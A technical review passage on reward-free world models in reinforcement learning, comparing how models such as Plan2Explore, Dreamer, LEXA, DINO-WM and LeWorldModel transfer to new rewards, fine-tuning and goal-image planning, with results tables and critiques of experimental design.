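Sekar and colleagues compared a reward-free model with a single-reward one on the cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. They trained Dreamer to run forward and then tested it, with no further interaction, on running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. They ran the same tests on Plan2Explore, which had explored the same environment without reward.

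The new reward for running backward is −v/10, where v is the forward speed in metres per second. The rewards for flipping forward and backward are ω/5 and −ω/5, where ω is the angular speed in radians per second. All three are clipped to lie between 0 and 1.

Dreamer did well at running forward but no better than random exploration on the other three tasks. Plan2Explore did well on all four. Sekar and colleagues conclude that Plan2Explore, unlike Dreamer, had learned a global model of the environment.

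The experiment shows a large difference between the two agents, but it doesn't separate two possible causes of Dreamer's failure. Dreamer had collected all its data while learning to run forward, so it had probably seen few backward strides or complete flips. Its latent state was also trained to predict the forward-running reward, which is 0 at every backward speed, so predicting it doesn't require the model to distinguish a slow backward run from a fast one.

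Two observations suggest that the data may have caused Dreamer's failure, though neither proves it. Dreamer's model was also trained to reconstruct images, which favors a latent state that encodes the cheetah's pose regardless of the reward. The random explorer failed in the same way without any task reward, so poor data can be enough to cause the failure.

A cleaner experiment would vary the data and the training loss separately:

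| | Data from learning to run forward | Data from reward-free exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Loss includes the forward-running reward | Dreamer in the cheetah test | Missing |
| Loss includes no reward | Missing | Plan2Explore in the cheetah test |

All four models would need the same architecture, number of stored transitions and amount of training. The experimenter would then relabel each model's data, train new reward heads and policies, and test them on the three new tasks. If the model in the lower left cell failed, the cause would be the forward-running data, since no reward had shaped its latent state. If the model in the upper right cell failed, the reward would have damaged the latent state despite good data. If both failed, each problem would be enough to prevent transfer by itself.

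### Later tests with newer agents

Rigter and colleagues provide better evidence that one model can serve several rewards. For each of four simulated domains, they trained a single DreamerV2 world model on data collected with Plan2Explore, then used the same relabelling procedure to train a separate policy for each task. The terrain changed from episode to episode, and in these runs the agents trained on terrains chosen uniformly at random. The scores below are averages over the worst 10 of 100 random terrains, with five seeds.

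| Robot and task | Plan2Explore | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk forward | 749 | 224 |
| Walker, walk backward | 730 | 311 |
| Walker, flip | 936 | 850 |
| Hopper, hop forward | 279 | 10 |
| Hopper, hop backward | 299 | 12 |

The same model supported opposite rewards almost equally well, which Dreamer could not do in the cheetah test. Flipping the reward is a weak test of exploration, because the random explorer's model handled it nearly as well. The experiment also had no reward-trained agent for comparison, so it doesn't show how much performance the agents lost by exploring without a task.

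Keller and colleagues tested 24 intrinsic rewards with DreamerV3, including disagreement. On 25 control tasks, many methods reached the reward-trained agent's score after 1 million steps. These agents received joint positions and speeds instead of images, which makes the tasks easier. The summary score was an interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the results, so a few failures as bad as the one on Reacher Hard would not show.

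Transfer was less reliable when the tasks required different objects. Keller and colleagues also let a simulated arm explore a kitchen and then trained policies for several tasks there. One exploration method led to success at the microwave task in every trial. None of the 24 methods led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only one had any success with the bottom burner, at 20%. In the survival game Craftax, zero-shot agents reached at most about half the score of reward-trained agents. Extending policy training in imagination from 50,000 to 500,000 updates didn't improve zero-shot performance further, so a shortage of policy training doesn't seem to explain the gap.

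Some "zero-shot" results test a new environment rather than a new reward. In *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained a driving agent by disagreement in one simulated town and ran its exploration policy unchanged in another. The agent never received a new reward, so the test measures how well its exploration behaviour works on new streets. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, a 2026 review, identifies a wider limit of the evidence for reward-free transfer, much of which comes from agents with a separate exploration stage. A household robot, by contrast, may have to explore while it works.

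### Holding the data fixed

Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, came closer to separating the effect of the loss from that of the data. They trained reward-aware and reward-free predictors from the same 20,000 starting states in each of four simulated environments. The reward-aware predictors learned from 32 reward functions, and the researchers then tested all the predictors on 16 new ones. For each new reward, a predictor had to choose the best first action from three or five options, followed by random actions for the rest of a 12-step sequence. The researchers also mixed 64 distracting signals, which the agent couldn't influence, into every number it observed.

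A reward-aware value predictor chose the best action 99% of the time for the cart-pole, 85% for a reaching arm and 61% for the cheetah. A reward-free world model that predicted the next observation scored 25% to 27% on these three, below chance (33%) on the cart-pole and slightly above chance (20%) on the other two. It had to compress its predictions into eight numbers and apparently used most of them for the distractions. A second reward-free model, which predicted only how the outcomes of different actions would differ, did best, scoring nearly 100% on the cart-pole, 96% on the arm and 64% on the cheetah. On the fourth environment, a walker, no method exceeded 32%.

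Leaving reward out of the loss therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer. A small model trained to predict everything can lose information needed to choose actions, just as a single-reward model can. However, the distractions were deliberately severe, and the test covered only the first action of a task.

The reward-aware predictor was trained on 32 random rewards, so its strong result also doesn't show that training on one reward is harmless. Each reward was a linear function of between 5 and 24 observed quantities, so 32 random ones are enough to make every test reward a linear combination of them, and value equivalence already allows transfer in that case. Repeating the experiment with one training reward would more closely match the missing cell in which a reward-shaped model learns from exploratory data.

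## Experiments that allow further training, and what carried the transfer

An agent that can practise a new task may learn what it missed while exploring. Fine-tuning experiments are therefore closer to how people would use a robot, but they are harder to interpret than reward swaps. A high final score might come from the pretrained world model, from a pretrained policy that already moves sensibly, or from the practice itself. To tell these apart, researchers reset some parts of the agent before practice and see how far the score falls.

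### The Unsupervised RL Benchmark

Laskin and colleagues' 2021 benchmark has three simulated robots with four tasks each. A two-legged walker, confined to a vertical plane, must stand, walk, run or flip. A quadruped must stand, walk, run or jump in three dimensions. A Jaco arm with a three-fingered gripper must reach one of four positions. After 2 million frames of reward-free exploration with one robot, the agent trains on each of that robot's tasks for 100,000 frames, starting each time from the same pretrained weights.

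Laskin and colleagues count the benchmark as solved when an agent given this short practice scores as well as one trained on the task for 2 million frames. None of the eight model-free methods they tested met this standard on most tasks. The best reached 40–70% of the reference score, and most methods lost 20–50% when they had to learn from camera images. In 9 of 18 comparisons, the final score stayed flat or fell as exploratory pretraining got longer.

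Rajeswar and colleagues attribute this to the limits on what a model-free agent can carry over. Its encoder, policy and value head all learn from the intrinsic reward, which is removed when further training begins, and none predicts the effects of actions. When they switched to DreamerV2, which has a world model, longer pretraining generally helped with every type of exploration they tried. In a separate experiment, average scores kept improving up to about 4 million frames.

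The table shows their average scores on the 12 tasks when agents learn from images. DrQ-v2 is a model-free agent, and Disagreement is DrQ-v2 pretrained with a model-free version of Plan2Explore's intrinsic reward.

| Agent | Reward-free pretraining | World model | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | No | 17.66% |
| DreamerV2 | No | Yes | 28.16% |
| Disagreement | Yes | No | 39.0% |
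| Plan2Explore | Yes | Yes | 76.59% |
| Plan2Explore, keeping only selected parts | Yes | Yes | 83.07% |
| The same, with the Dyna-MPC planner | Yes | Yes | 88.86% |
| Full method, with a different intrinsic reward | Yes | Yes | 93.59% |

Pretraining added 21 points for the model-free agent and 48 for the agent with a world model. The 39.0% score is relative to the benchmark's own expert, while the world-model agents' scores are relative to a Dreamer agent trained for 2 million frames. The mismatch hardly matters, because 39.0% becomes about 38% on the Dreamer scale. Better adaptation and exploration add 17 points in the last three rows, much less than the gain from pretraining a world model.

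The full method's intrinsic reward measures how much each new observation changes the model's estimate of the latent state. The method averaged 93.59%, with some variation across tasks. The agent beat the reference on Walker Flip, with a return of 938 against 778, but reached only 71% of the reference return on Quadruped Run (642 against 904).

This is stronger evidence for reusable models than many other fine-tuning results. The agent trains only on new data during practice, so the benefit of pretraining comes from the copied weights rather than from stored recordings. Exploration also requires a modest amount of data, because one run serves four tasks. The total is 2.4 million frames per robot, compared with 8 million for four reference agents, although the reference agents may not have needed all their frames to reach similar scores.

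### Keeping the model, resetting the critic

Rajeswar and colleagues tested which pretrained parts mattered by copying different combinations of them into new agents and averaging the results over all their exploration methods. Copying the world model improved performance most, while copying the value head, or critic, consistently reduced it.

The old critic still predicts intrinsic reward. After thorough exploration, standing still offers a walker almost nothing new, so the critic gives a low value to the posture that the standing task rewards. It would steer the policy away from the goal until it relearned its values.

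The pretrained policy helped slightly on the walker and a lot on the quadruped, which have dense rewards that respond to almost any movement. It hurt performance on the arm, whose sparse reward is available only near the target. A random policy kept the arm near its starting position, which was usually closer to the target than where exploration policies took it.

The researchers tested this explanation by varying the size of the rewarded area around the arm's target. The disadvantage of starting from the exploration policy grew as the area shrank. Deciding whether to keep the policy therefore requires knowing roughly how dense the new reward is before further training begins.

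*Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) documents another weakness of exploration policies. In a simple simulated environment, several methods discovered many different states during training, but each individual policy often stayed in one small area. An agent that copies only the final policy loses much of that variety. A world model is more likely to retain it because it trains on data from the whole exploration phase.

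Discarding both the policy and the critic also slows learning at first, even when the world model is accurate. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that a new, random critic predicts similar values for all states, so its training error can be low even though its predictions don't yet distinguish good states from bad ones.

### How Dyna-MPC works

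The planner that Rajeswar and colleagues designed, Dyna-MPC, adds model-predictive control to imagination training. Before each real step, the agent searches for a better action than its policy alone would choose:

1. It draws 512 sequences of actions, each five steps long, from a normal distribution, and adds a small number of sequences proposed by the policy.
2. The world model predicts where each sequence leads. The reward head scores the imagined steps, and the critic estimates the rewards that would follow.
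3. The agent keeps the 64 best sequences and moves the centre of the distribution towards them.
4. It repeats the search 12 times and then takes an action drawn from the final distribution for the first step.

If Πᵢ is one of the 64 best sequences and Vᵢ is its estimated return, the new centre is

μ = Σᵢ ρᵢΠᵢ, where ρᵢ = exp(τVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τVⱼ).

The constant τ controls how strongly the best sequences dominate the average. At the next time step, the search starts from the previous plan shifted forward by one step, which saves computation.

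Earlier hybrid planners such as TD-MPC trained their policy and critic on stored transitions from older policies. Dyna-MPC trains them on imagined trajectories from the current policy, so it makes more use of the pretrained model and needs no correction for outdated data. Dyna-MPC improved the average score for all three robots.

### What the practice repaired

A pretrained model can also plan for a task before any practice on it, if the agent has a reward head for that task. Rajeswar and colleagues tried this with Plan2Explore models and a simpler planner that looked 15 steps ahead and had no critic. Without practice, this planner did better than an agent trained from scratch for 100,000 frames, but it generally performed poorly. It usually did much better after 100,000 frames of practice. Its short horizon may have limited performance both before and after practice, but it can't explain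 the difference between the two.

The researchers tested whether fine-tuning changed the dynamics model. They froze the decoder so that latent states kept the same meaning, then compared the old and new models' predictions along an expert's trajectories. The pretrained model tended to do worst, relative to the fine-tuned one, on the tasks where the predictions had changed most (correlation −0.62, p = 0.03). With only 12 tasks, the evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that fine-tuning fills gaps in the model. A high score after fine-tuning doesn't show that the original model was accurate.

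Agents also spend some of their practice finding the reward. A reward head trained in advance helped the arm, which otherwise had to find the small rewarded area by trial and error, but it made little difference for the walker and quadruped.

### Disturbed robots

The benchmark robot behaves the same way during exploration and practice, which favours a learned model. Rajeswar and colleagues therefore ran two walking tasks with disturbances from the Real-World RL suite, a set of control problems that imitate faults in physical robots. The agents explored with undisturbed robots, then practised for 100,000 frames with delayed actions, delayed rewards, random noise and altered legs. At the easiest level, actions took effect 3 steps late and rewards arrived 10 steps late. At the hardest level, these delays were 9 and 40 steps, the noise was ten times as strong, and the quadruped's maximum shin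 length rose from 0.3 to 1.4 simulator units.

The pretrained agents generally beat agents trained from scratch for the same 100,000 frames. With the quadruped at the easy and medium levels, they also beat a Dreamer agent that had practised in the disturbed environment for 1 million frames. At these two levels, they had a strong lead over agents pretrained on random actions, so better exploration was still useful after the robot changed. Because all of these agents kept updating their models during practice, the test shows that the old model was a good starting point for relearning, but not how accurate its predictions were after the change.

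### Crossing model-based and model-free agents

Plan2Explore uses a world model both to explore and to learn the task, so comparing it with model-free Disagreement changes two things at once. In *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer*, Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) varied these separately by pretraining with one type of agent and fine-tuning with another.

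The model-based agent is a variant of MuZero, which plans with a tree search. The researchers added a self-prediction loss that penalizes errors in predicted latent states, similar to the one in TD-MPC2. The model-free agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action without predicting future states. It has the same encoder, output heads and self-prediction loss as the MuZero agent, so the researchers could copy weights between the two. However, a model-free agent can't use pretrained dynamics, and a model-based agent must learn dynamics from scratch if its pretraining was model-free.

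Both types explored with random network distillation, in which the agent tries to predict the output of a fixed random network and earns intrinsic reward for its errors, which occur mostly on unfamiliar observations. The MuZero agent's latent state had to predict this intrinsic reward, so it was still shaped by a reward signal, though not by task reward.

The main test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. After exploring for 150 million steps, the agents practised with reward for 1 million. If sᵢ is the percentage of training episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the score is

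S = exp[(1/22) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1.

This formula favours agents that sometimes manage difficult achievements over agents that repeat the easy ones.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuning | Crafter score | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Model-based | 16.4 | 12.7 |
| Model-based | Model-free | 8.8 | 5.0 |
| Model-free | Model-based | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| Model-free | Model-free | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| None | Model-based | 4.4 | 8.5 |

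Most of the benefit depended on using a model in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Compared with the fully model-free agent, model-based pretraining alone raised the score by 2.1 points and model-based fine-tuning alone lowered it by 0.5, but together they raised it by 9.7. These results are consistent with the pretrained dynamics model containing useful information that only a model-based learner could apply.

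The model-based agent also explored better, though, and unlocked more achievements during pretraining, so its advantage may come partly from better data and a better policy as well as from the dynamics. The two measures also rank the middle rows differently. The score covers all the training episodes, so early success raises it, while the reward measures performance at the end of training. By final reward, the agent trained from scratch did better than both agents with model-free fine-tuning. This is weak evidence about whether pretraining helped them, because the agent trained from scratch was model-based and the experiment did not include a model-free agent trained from scratch.

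The amount of interaction used for pretraining is a much larger concern here than on the Unsupervised RL Benchmark, because the 150 million exploration steps aren't counted among the transfer agent's steps and Crafter has only one reward function that can benefit from them. With no pretraining, DreamerV3 scored 14.5 ± 1.6 after 1 million steps, which overlaps with the transfer agent's 16.4 ± 1.5. A stronger learner can apparently achieve much of the improvement that MuZero got from pretraining.

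The comparison with training from scratch has another weakness. During practice, the pretrained agents took 99% of their training data from replayed experience, while the agent trained from scratch was set to take 80%. Heavier replay can help an agent learn more from each new step, so it may explain part of the gap between 16.4 and 4.4.

### Dynamics or policy?

Walker and colleagues reset pretrained parts of their best Crafter agent. They used the same fine-tuning settings throughout, which makes these comparisons fairer than the one with the agent trained from scratch. Resetting the heads that predict rewards, values and actions for imagined states caused a small drop in performance. Resetting the dynamics model as well caused a further drop, so the pretrained dynamics model contained useful knowledge.

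Performance fell again when Walker and colleagues reset the policy prior, the head that suggests actions for the current state. Resetting the reward and value heads made no visible difference. MuZero uses the policy prior to choose which branches of the search tree to examine first, so a good prior keeps it from wasting its limited search on useless actions. Walker and colleagues suggest that methods such as Plan2Explore, which transfer only the model, could benefit from transferring policy components too.

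They always removed the dynamics before the policy, so they never tested a pretrained model without a pretrained policy. Keller and colleagues' Craftax result covers that case, because Craftax is a faster version of the same game and their agents started practice with a new policy. Their best agent did much better than training from scratch, which shows that a pretrained policy can help but isn't essential.

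Keller and colleagues also found that too much training in an imperfect model can make a policy adapt worse later. They started practice with policies that had trained in imagination for about 5,000, 50,000 or 500,000 updates on the new task. On the walker with camera images, more imagination training improved results both before and after practice. In Craftax, it made adaptation worse, and policies with 500,000 updates adapted much worse than the others. They suggest that the model was accurate for familiar situations but not for those needed for further progress. Long training in such a model may commit the policy to behavior suited only to the familiar situations, even though the reward is correct.

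### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

RoboDesk, the second environment that Walker and colleagues used, is close to the ideal case for a reusable model because only the reward changes between exploration and practice. A simulated arm works at a desk with the same objects throughout, though their positions vary. Across nine tasks with sparse rewards, the agent with model-based pretraining learned faster than one trained from scratch, but its final success rate was no higher. The speedup was clearest on difficult tasks, such as lifting a ball or putting a block on a shelf, and less obvious on easy ones, such as opening a drawer.

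An agent's success at a task during exploration didn't predict how much pretraining later helped with that task, so the benefit probably didn't come from repeating behaviour the agent had found by accident.

Meta-World was harder because the objects changed. The agents explored ten simulated tasks with a robot arm and then practised five others, some with objects they had never seen. Model-based pretraining gave a small advantage over training from scratch for about the first 20 million frames, and none after that. Model-free pretraining slowed learning. Walker and colleagues think this is because only knowledge of the arm carried over, which wasn't enough. When they repeated the component ablation on Meta-World, all the versions performed about equally because there was little transfer.

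The agents in this experiment practised for about 85 million frames, which gave an agent trained from scratch plenty of time to catch up. An experiment that stopped after 100,000 frames, as the Unsupervised RL Benchmark does, would have measured only the period in which pretraining helped, though the benefit was small even then.

### When a pretrained model is not enough

In most of these experiments the agent collects its own pretraining data. Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025) instead started from 60,000 existing recordings without reward labels, covering six types of robot (*Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*). They trained large Dreamer-style models on these recordings and fine-tuned them on 72 tasks with camera images as input.

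Fine-tuning the pretrained model in the usual way worked well on Walker Run, where curiosity-driven agents had produced varied data. It failed on difficult Meta-World tasks, where the data were narrower. Zhao and colleagues identify three causes:

- The agent's early attempts lead to situations that the recordings don't cover, where the model is inaccurate.
- As the model trains on these poor attempts, it forgets what it learned from the recordings.
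- Imagination training starts from states in the new data, so if the agent has never been near the goal, its imagined trajectories rarely get there either.

The remedy is to keep using the old data during practice. The agent retrieves the recordings whose first image is most similar to its own first camera image. It continues to train the model on these recordings and starts imagined rollouts from them. It also trains a second policy to imitate them, which takes over for random stretches of some early episodes. Neither technique needs reward labels for the old data.

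With 150,000 samples per task, the full method averaged a 75% success rate on Meta-World, compared with 36% for DreamerV3 trained from scratch. On the locomotion tasks, its average return was 618, compared with 321 for DreamerV3. On Shelf Place, a hard-exploration task, it succeeded 80% of the time, while DreamerV3 never succeeded within the same budget. In the ablation, pretraining alone was not enough on the difficult tasks, so much of the transfer came from the stored data and the imitation policy.

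These results don't show transfer to unfamiliar tasks in Meta-World. The recordings cover the same 50 tasks and came from TD-MPC2 agents with noise added to their actions. TD-MPC2 learns from reward, so the task rewards probably shaped the data even though the world model was trained without them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested which parts of the model to keep training. On Quadruped Walk, updating the whole model worked best. *Simulation Distillation* (2026), which moves world models from simulation to physical robots, reports nearly the opposite. Updating the encoder there caused a complete loss of performance, because the frozen reward and value heads did not work with the new latent states. The results differ because Zhao and colleagues' agent receives rewards during practice and can retrain its heads to match a changing encoder. The physical robots generally lack accurate reward labels,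 so the encoder has to stay compatible with the old heads while the dynamics adapt.

Pretraining the policy can matter more when its original reward resembles the new one. For a humanoid robot learning to walk at a set speed, *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) found that policy pretraining was essential for avoiding poor solutions, while pretraining the world model made fine-tuning faster and more stable. That policy had already trained with task rewards in simulation, an advantage that a policy trained only to explore lacks.

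## Experiments with goal images in place of rewards

In fine-tuning experiments, the agent practices on the new task, which makes it hard to tell how much the pretrained model contributed. Goal-image tests remove both the practice and the reward labels. However, images can define only some of the tasks that rewards can, and the results depend heavily on how the agent measures its distance from the goal image.

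### The tasks a picture can define

Let z_g be the latent state that the encoder computes from the goal image. An agent that pursues the goal is in effect maximising the reward

r_g(z) = −d(z, z_g),

where d is some measure of distance. A new picture changes z_g, but every task has this form. A photograph can tell the desk arm to close the drawer. It can't tell the arm to close the drawer gently, to keep the mug moving, or to leave the drawer either fully open or fully shut. A still image also doesn't show speed, so it couldn't express any of the four rewards in the cheetah test, which all depend on how fast the robot runs or spins.

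The choice of d matters as much as the choice of goal image. Researchers usually judge success by a physical criterion, such as the error in the robot's joint angles, but the agent optimises only d. If d ranks outcomes differently from the physical criterion, the agent can fail even with a perfect model of the dynamics.

### LEXA's explorer and achiever

LEXA, the goal-image agent of Mendonca and colleagues, trains two policies inside one reward-free world model. The explorer seeks disagreement between forecasts, as Plan2Explore does. The achiever takes a goal image as an extra input and learns to reach it. Training repeats four steps:

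1. The agent trains the world model on its stored images and actions.
2. The explorer trains on imagined trajectories to find situations where the forecasts disagree.
3. The agent draws goal images at random from its own past, and the achiever trains on imagined trajectories to get close to them. Its value head also receives the goal.
4. The agent runs both policies in the real environment and stores the results. The achiever's episodes help correct the model along the routes that lead to goals.

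Mendonca and colleagues turned the angle between latent vectors into a reward by taking its cosine:

r_g(z) = z · z_g / (‖z‖ ‖z_g‖)

The alternative is temporal distance. A small network learns to estimate the number of time steps between two images by training on pairs of states from the achiever's imagined trajectories. If two states are k steps apart in a trajectory of length H, the network should output k/H. It also trains on pairs from different trajectories, labeled with the maximum distance. Without these pairs, it would give poor estimates for distant goals.

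The test set has 40 goal images in four simulated domains. Twelve show poses for a two-legged walker and twelve for a quadruped. The others show a robot arm with two blocks and two bins, or a kitchen with a microwave, kettle, cabinets and other objects. The table gives the final success rates, averaged over the goals in each domain.

| Domain | LEXA, cosine | LEXA, temporal | Best earlier method |
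|---|---|---|---|
| Walker poses | 73.06% | 36.72% | 40.00% |
| Quadruped poses | 56.11% | 31.39% | 22.50% |
| Blocks and bins | 45.83% | 69.44% | 35.42% |
| Kitchen | 6.02% | 37.50% | 0.23% |

Cosine distance works better than temporal distance on poses, because the robot directly controls almost everything that differs between the images and the agent doesn't have to learn the distance. When the scene contains objects, cosine distance rewards the agent too much for matching the arm's position. Temporal distance rewards this little, because moving the arm takes only a few steps, whereas moving a block into a bin takes many. Temporal distance has its largest advantage in the kitchen, where there are more objects and they are harder to see.

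Averaged over the four domains, the cosine measure scores 45% and temporal distance scores 44%. Choosing the better measure for each domain raises the average to 59%. The experimenter's knowledge of the task therefore affects the result, even though nobody writes a reward function.

Exploration also matters. The best earlier method on the first three domains is Dynamic Distance Learning, which learns a temporal distance but has no separate explorer. When Mendonca and colleagues reimplemented it with LEXA's world model, it slightly beat LEXA's temporal version on walker poses. But it solved only half as many block tasks and no kitchen tasks, probably because it rarely moved the objects while exploring.

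These results measure the transfer of a policy as well as a model. At test time, LEXA uses the model to track the current latent state and the already trained achiever to choose actions, without planning. Mendonca and colleagues didn't test a new policy with the old model, so we can't tell from the success rates how well the dynamics model would have worked without the trained achiever.

They also made goal images for some of the control tasks on which Sekar and colleagues had tested Plan2Explore. LEXA scored far higher than Plan2Explore on Walker Stand (957 against 331) and Reacher Hard (937 against 66), but the two averaged about the same on the other five tasks (896 and 881). The tasks suited still images because they involved standing, balancing, reaching or catching rather than running or hopping.

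LEXA picks its practice goals at random from past experience, and many lead nowhere new. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) replaced this random choice with a search. For each candidate goal, the world model predicts where the current achiever would end up, and a value head estimates how much the explorer could discover from there. The agent pursues the goal with the highest estimate, then explores for the rest of the episode. With this method, a four-legged robot learned to cross a long maze and an arm learned to stack three blocks. The goals were vectors of positions and joint angles, so the experiments tested exploration and goal reaching but not image comparison.

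### Planning towards a goal embedding

Later systems replaced the achiever with planning. They learn a model from fixed recordings, then search for actions that reach each new goal image. No policy carries over from training, so success depends on the encoder, the dynamics model, the distance measure and the search.

Most of them use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples and refines action sequences much as Dyna-MPC does, but has no reward head, critic or policy to help it. If the model predicts that a sequence will end in the latent state ẑ_H, the cost of that sequence is

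C = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖².

The search moves towards the sequences with the lowest costs, and the agent replans from new camera images as it acts. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) points out that CEM ranks the sequences by this cost alone.

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) takes its encoder from DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images. The encoder can't collapse because it is never updated. It describes each patch of the image separately, and a second network learns to predict how the patches change after an action. The model reached 98% and 96% of goals in two navigation tasks, 92% with a simulated arm and 90% in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. When the researchers used an encoder that gives one summary vector for the whole image, success on Push-T fell to 44%, which suggests that the planner needs spatial detail.

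Zhou and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on the same recordings without rewards. DreamerV3 reached every navigation goal but only 64% of the arm goals and 30% of the Push-T goals. TD-MPC2 never reached a goal in any of the four tasks. Its latent states may have collapsed, since a consistency loss doesn't prevent that when no reward shapes the encoder. Because all the models compared were reward-free, these results don't show how any of them would compare with a model trained on one task's reward.

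*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains its encoder and dynamics together from camera images, with no pretrained vision model. Its loss has two terms:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + 0.1 · SIGReg(Z)

The first term is the error in predicting the next latent state. SIGReg, which prevents collapse, pushes the batch of latent vectors Z towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. To do this, it projects the vectors onto 1,024 random lines and tests whether the values on each line look normally distributed. The model has about 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

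*Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) reports success rates for LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on four tasks. LeWorldModel did better on Push-T (96% against 74%) and on Reacher, a two-joint arm (86% against 79%). DINO-WM did better on TwoRoom, a simple navigation task (100% against 87%), and on OGBench-Cube, where an arm moves a cube (86% against 74%). Maes and colleagues suggest that TwoRoom has too few degrees of freedom to fill a high-dimensional normal distribution, so SIGReg may distort the latent space. Fast LeWorldModel predicts the result of a whole action sequence directly instead of chaining one-step predictions, and raised LeWorldModel's average success rate from 85.8% to 90.5%.

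Scores from different papers are hard to compare because inputs and planning settings differ. DINO-WM's 74% on Push-T was measured without the readings of the robot's own position that the original system could use. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) retrained LeWorldModel from its public code and tested it under a different protocol, where it reached only 59.4% of Push-T goals. The paper's own model turns each robot's numerical actions into sentences so that one predictor can learn from several robots and tasks. It averaged 72.1% on five simulated tasks, compared with 64.6% for the best models trained separately.

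### FIRM-WM's matched comparison

*FIRM-WM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness in using one latent vector for both prediction and goal comparison. The model needs a sliding cube's speed to predict where the cube will stop, but a goal image doesn't show speed. FIRM-WM therefore splits its latent state into a configuration, such as the cube's position, and 128 other numbers that describe motion and contact. The model uses both parts to make predictions, but the planner compares only the configuration with the goal.

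The training data also differ. An ordinary recording shows the result of one action at each moment, but CEM has to compare hundreds of alternatives, so Wu and colleagues repeatedly reset the simulator to the same recorded state and tried different actions from it. They tested FIRM-WM and the released LeWorldModel on the same 100 trials per task and with the same search budget. In each round, CEM drew 300 sequences of 25 actions and kept the best 30.

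| Task | FIRM-WM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Reacher | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| OGBench-Cube | 88.0% | 70.0% |
| Push-T | 75.7% | 90.0% |

The FIRM-WM scores are averages over three training runs. Every run beat LeWorldModel on the first three tasks and lost to it on Push-T, where the agent stays in contact with the block for long periods. Wu and colleagues think their compact model can't represent this contact well enough.

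The comparison matches the planners but not the information available in training. FIRM-WM learned its configuration from labels giving true positions and angles, while LeWorldModel was trained without them. These labels aren't rewards, but they identify the quantities that future goals will involve. On OGBench-Cube, a version of FIRM-WM without the simulator resets scored 79.7%, so roughly half of the 18-point gain came from the labels and the architecture, and the rest came from adding the resets. A physical robot usually has no such labels and can't be returned to exactly the same state hundreds of times.

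### Accurate predictions and bad plans

A planner needs the model to rank actions correctly. Suppose the desk arm can push a mug to the left or right of a lamp. If the model's predictions for both pushes are off by 2 cm in the same direction, the better push may still rank first. A smaller error that affects only one push can reverse the order. The average prediction error doesn't distinguish these cases, and researchers usually measure it on recorded actions, not on the untried ones a planner considers. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) draws the same distinction between matching observed futures and ranking alternative ones.

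A model can have low prediction error and still fail at planning, and the extreme case is encoder collapse. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a planner whose latent prediction error on a cube task fell almost to zero because the encoder had collapsed to a trivially predictable latent state. The agent never reached the goal. That architecture had no explicit protection against collapse, so the result doesn't apply directly to LeWorldModel.

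Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, checked the rankings directly by executing the action sequences that two released planners had considered. Choosing actions by latent distance worked better than chance overall, but it often missed a successful sequence that the search had already found. In a maze task, the agent succeeded in 91% of episodes even though the top-ranked sequence at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random one. Wide searches and frequent replanning made up for the poor rankings. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model ranks actions well.

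In *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the proposed explanation is that some latent spaces blur the effects of different actions. If pushing left and pushing right change the latent state in almost the same way, a planner has little basis for choosing between them. To measure this, Chen and colleagues freeze the world model and train a small network h to recover the action from the latent states before and after it. The lowest achievable error is

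R* = min_h E‖h(z_t, z_{t+1}) − a_t‖².

They train one such network on real transitions, where z_{t+1} is the encoding of the next image, and another on predicted transitions, where the model supplies z_{t+1}. Testing each network on both kinds gives a 2 × 2 table of errors. If a network works on predicted transitions but fails on real ones, the model represents actions in a way that doesn't match their real effects. This can happen easily because the predictor receives the action as an input and can leave a trace of it in its output.

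On OGBench-Cube, models with lower prediction loss tended to plan better, with a rank correlation of 0.50. Lower error in recovering actions from real transitions was more strongly associated with better planning, with a correlation of 0.81. Chen and colleagues then added this error to LeWorldModel's training loss, using real transitions, predicted ones or both.

| Extra training on OGBench-Cube | Action error, real transitions | Action error, predicted transitions | Planning success |
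|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.65 | 37 | 74% |
| Real transitions | 15.87 | 15 | 84% |
| Predicted transitions | 33.77 | 11 | 78% |
| Both | 15.40 | 9 | 84% |

Making actions easier to recover from predicted transitions helped much less than making them easier to recover from real ones, which supports the explanation. The evidence from TwoRoom is weaker. Training on real transitions raised success from 87% to 92%, but the action error hardly changed (80.26 to 79.56), so something else must account for most of that gain. Training on predicted transitions did slightly better, at 94%.

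### Distance and reachability

A planner can also fail because two states are close in latent space but many steps apart. In the Wall task, the agent must pass through a door to reach the other side of the wall. Two points on opposite sides look similar in a camera image, so a plan that ends against the wall can score well even though the agent needs a long detour to reach the goal.

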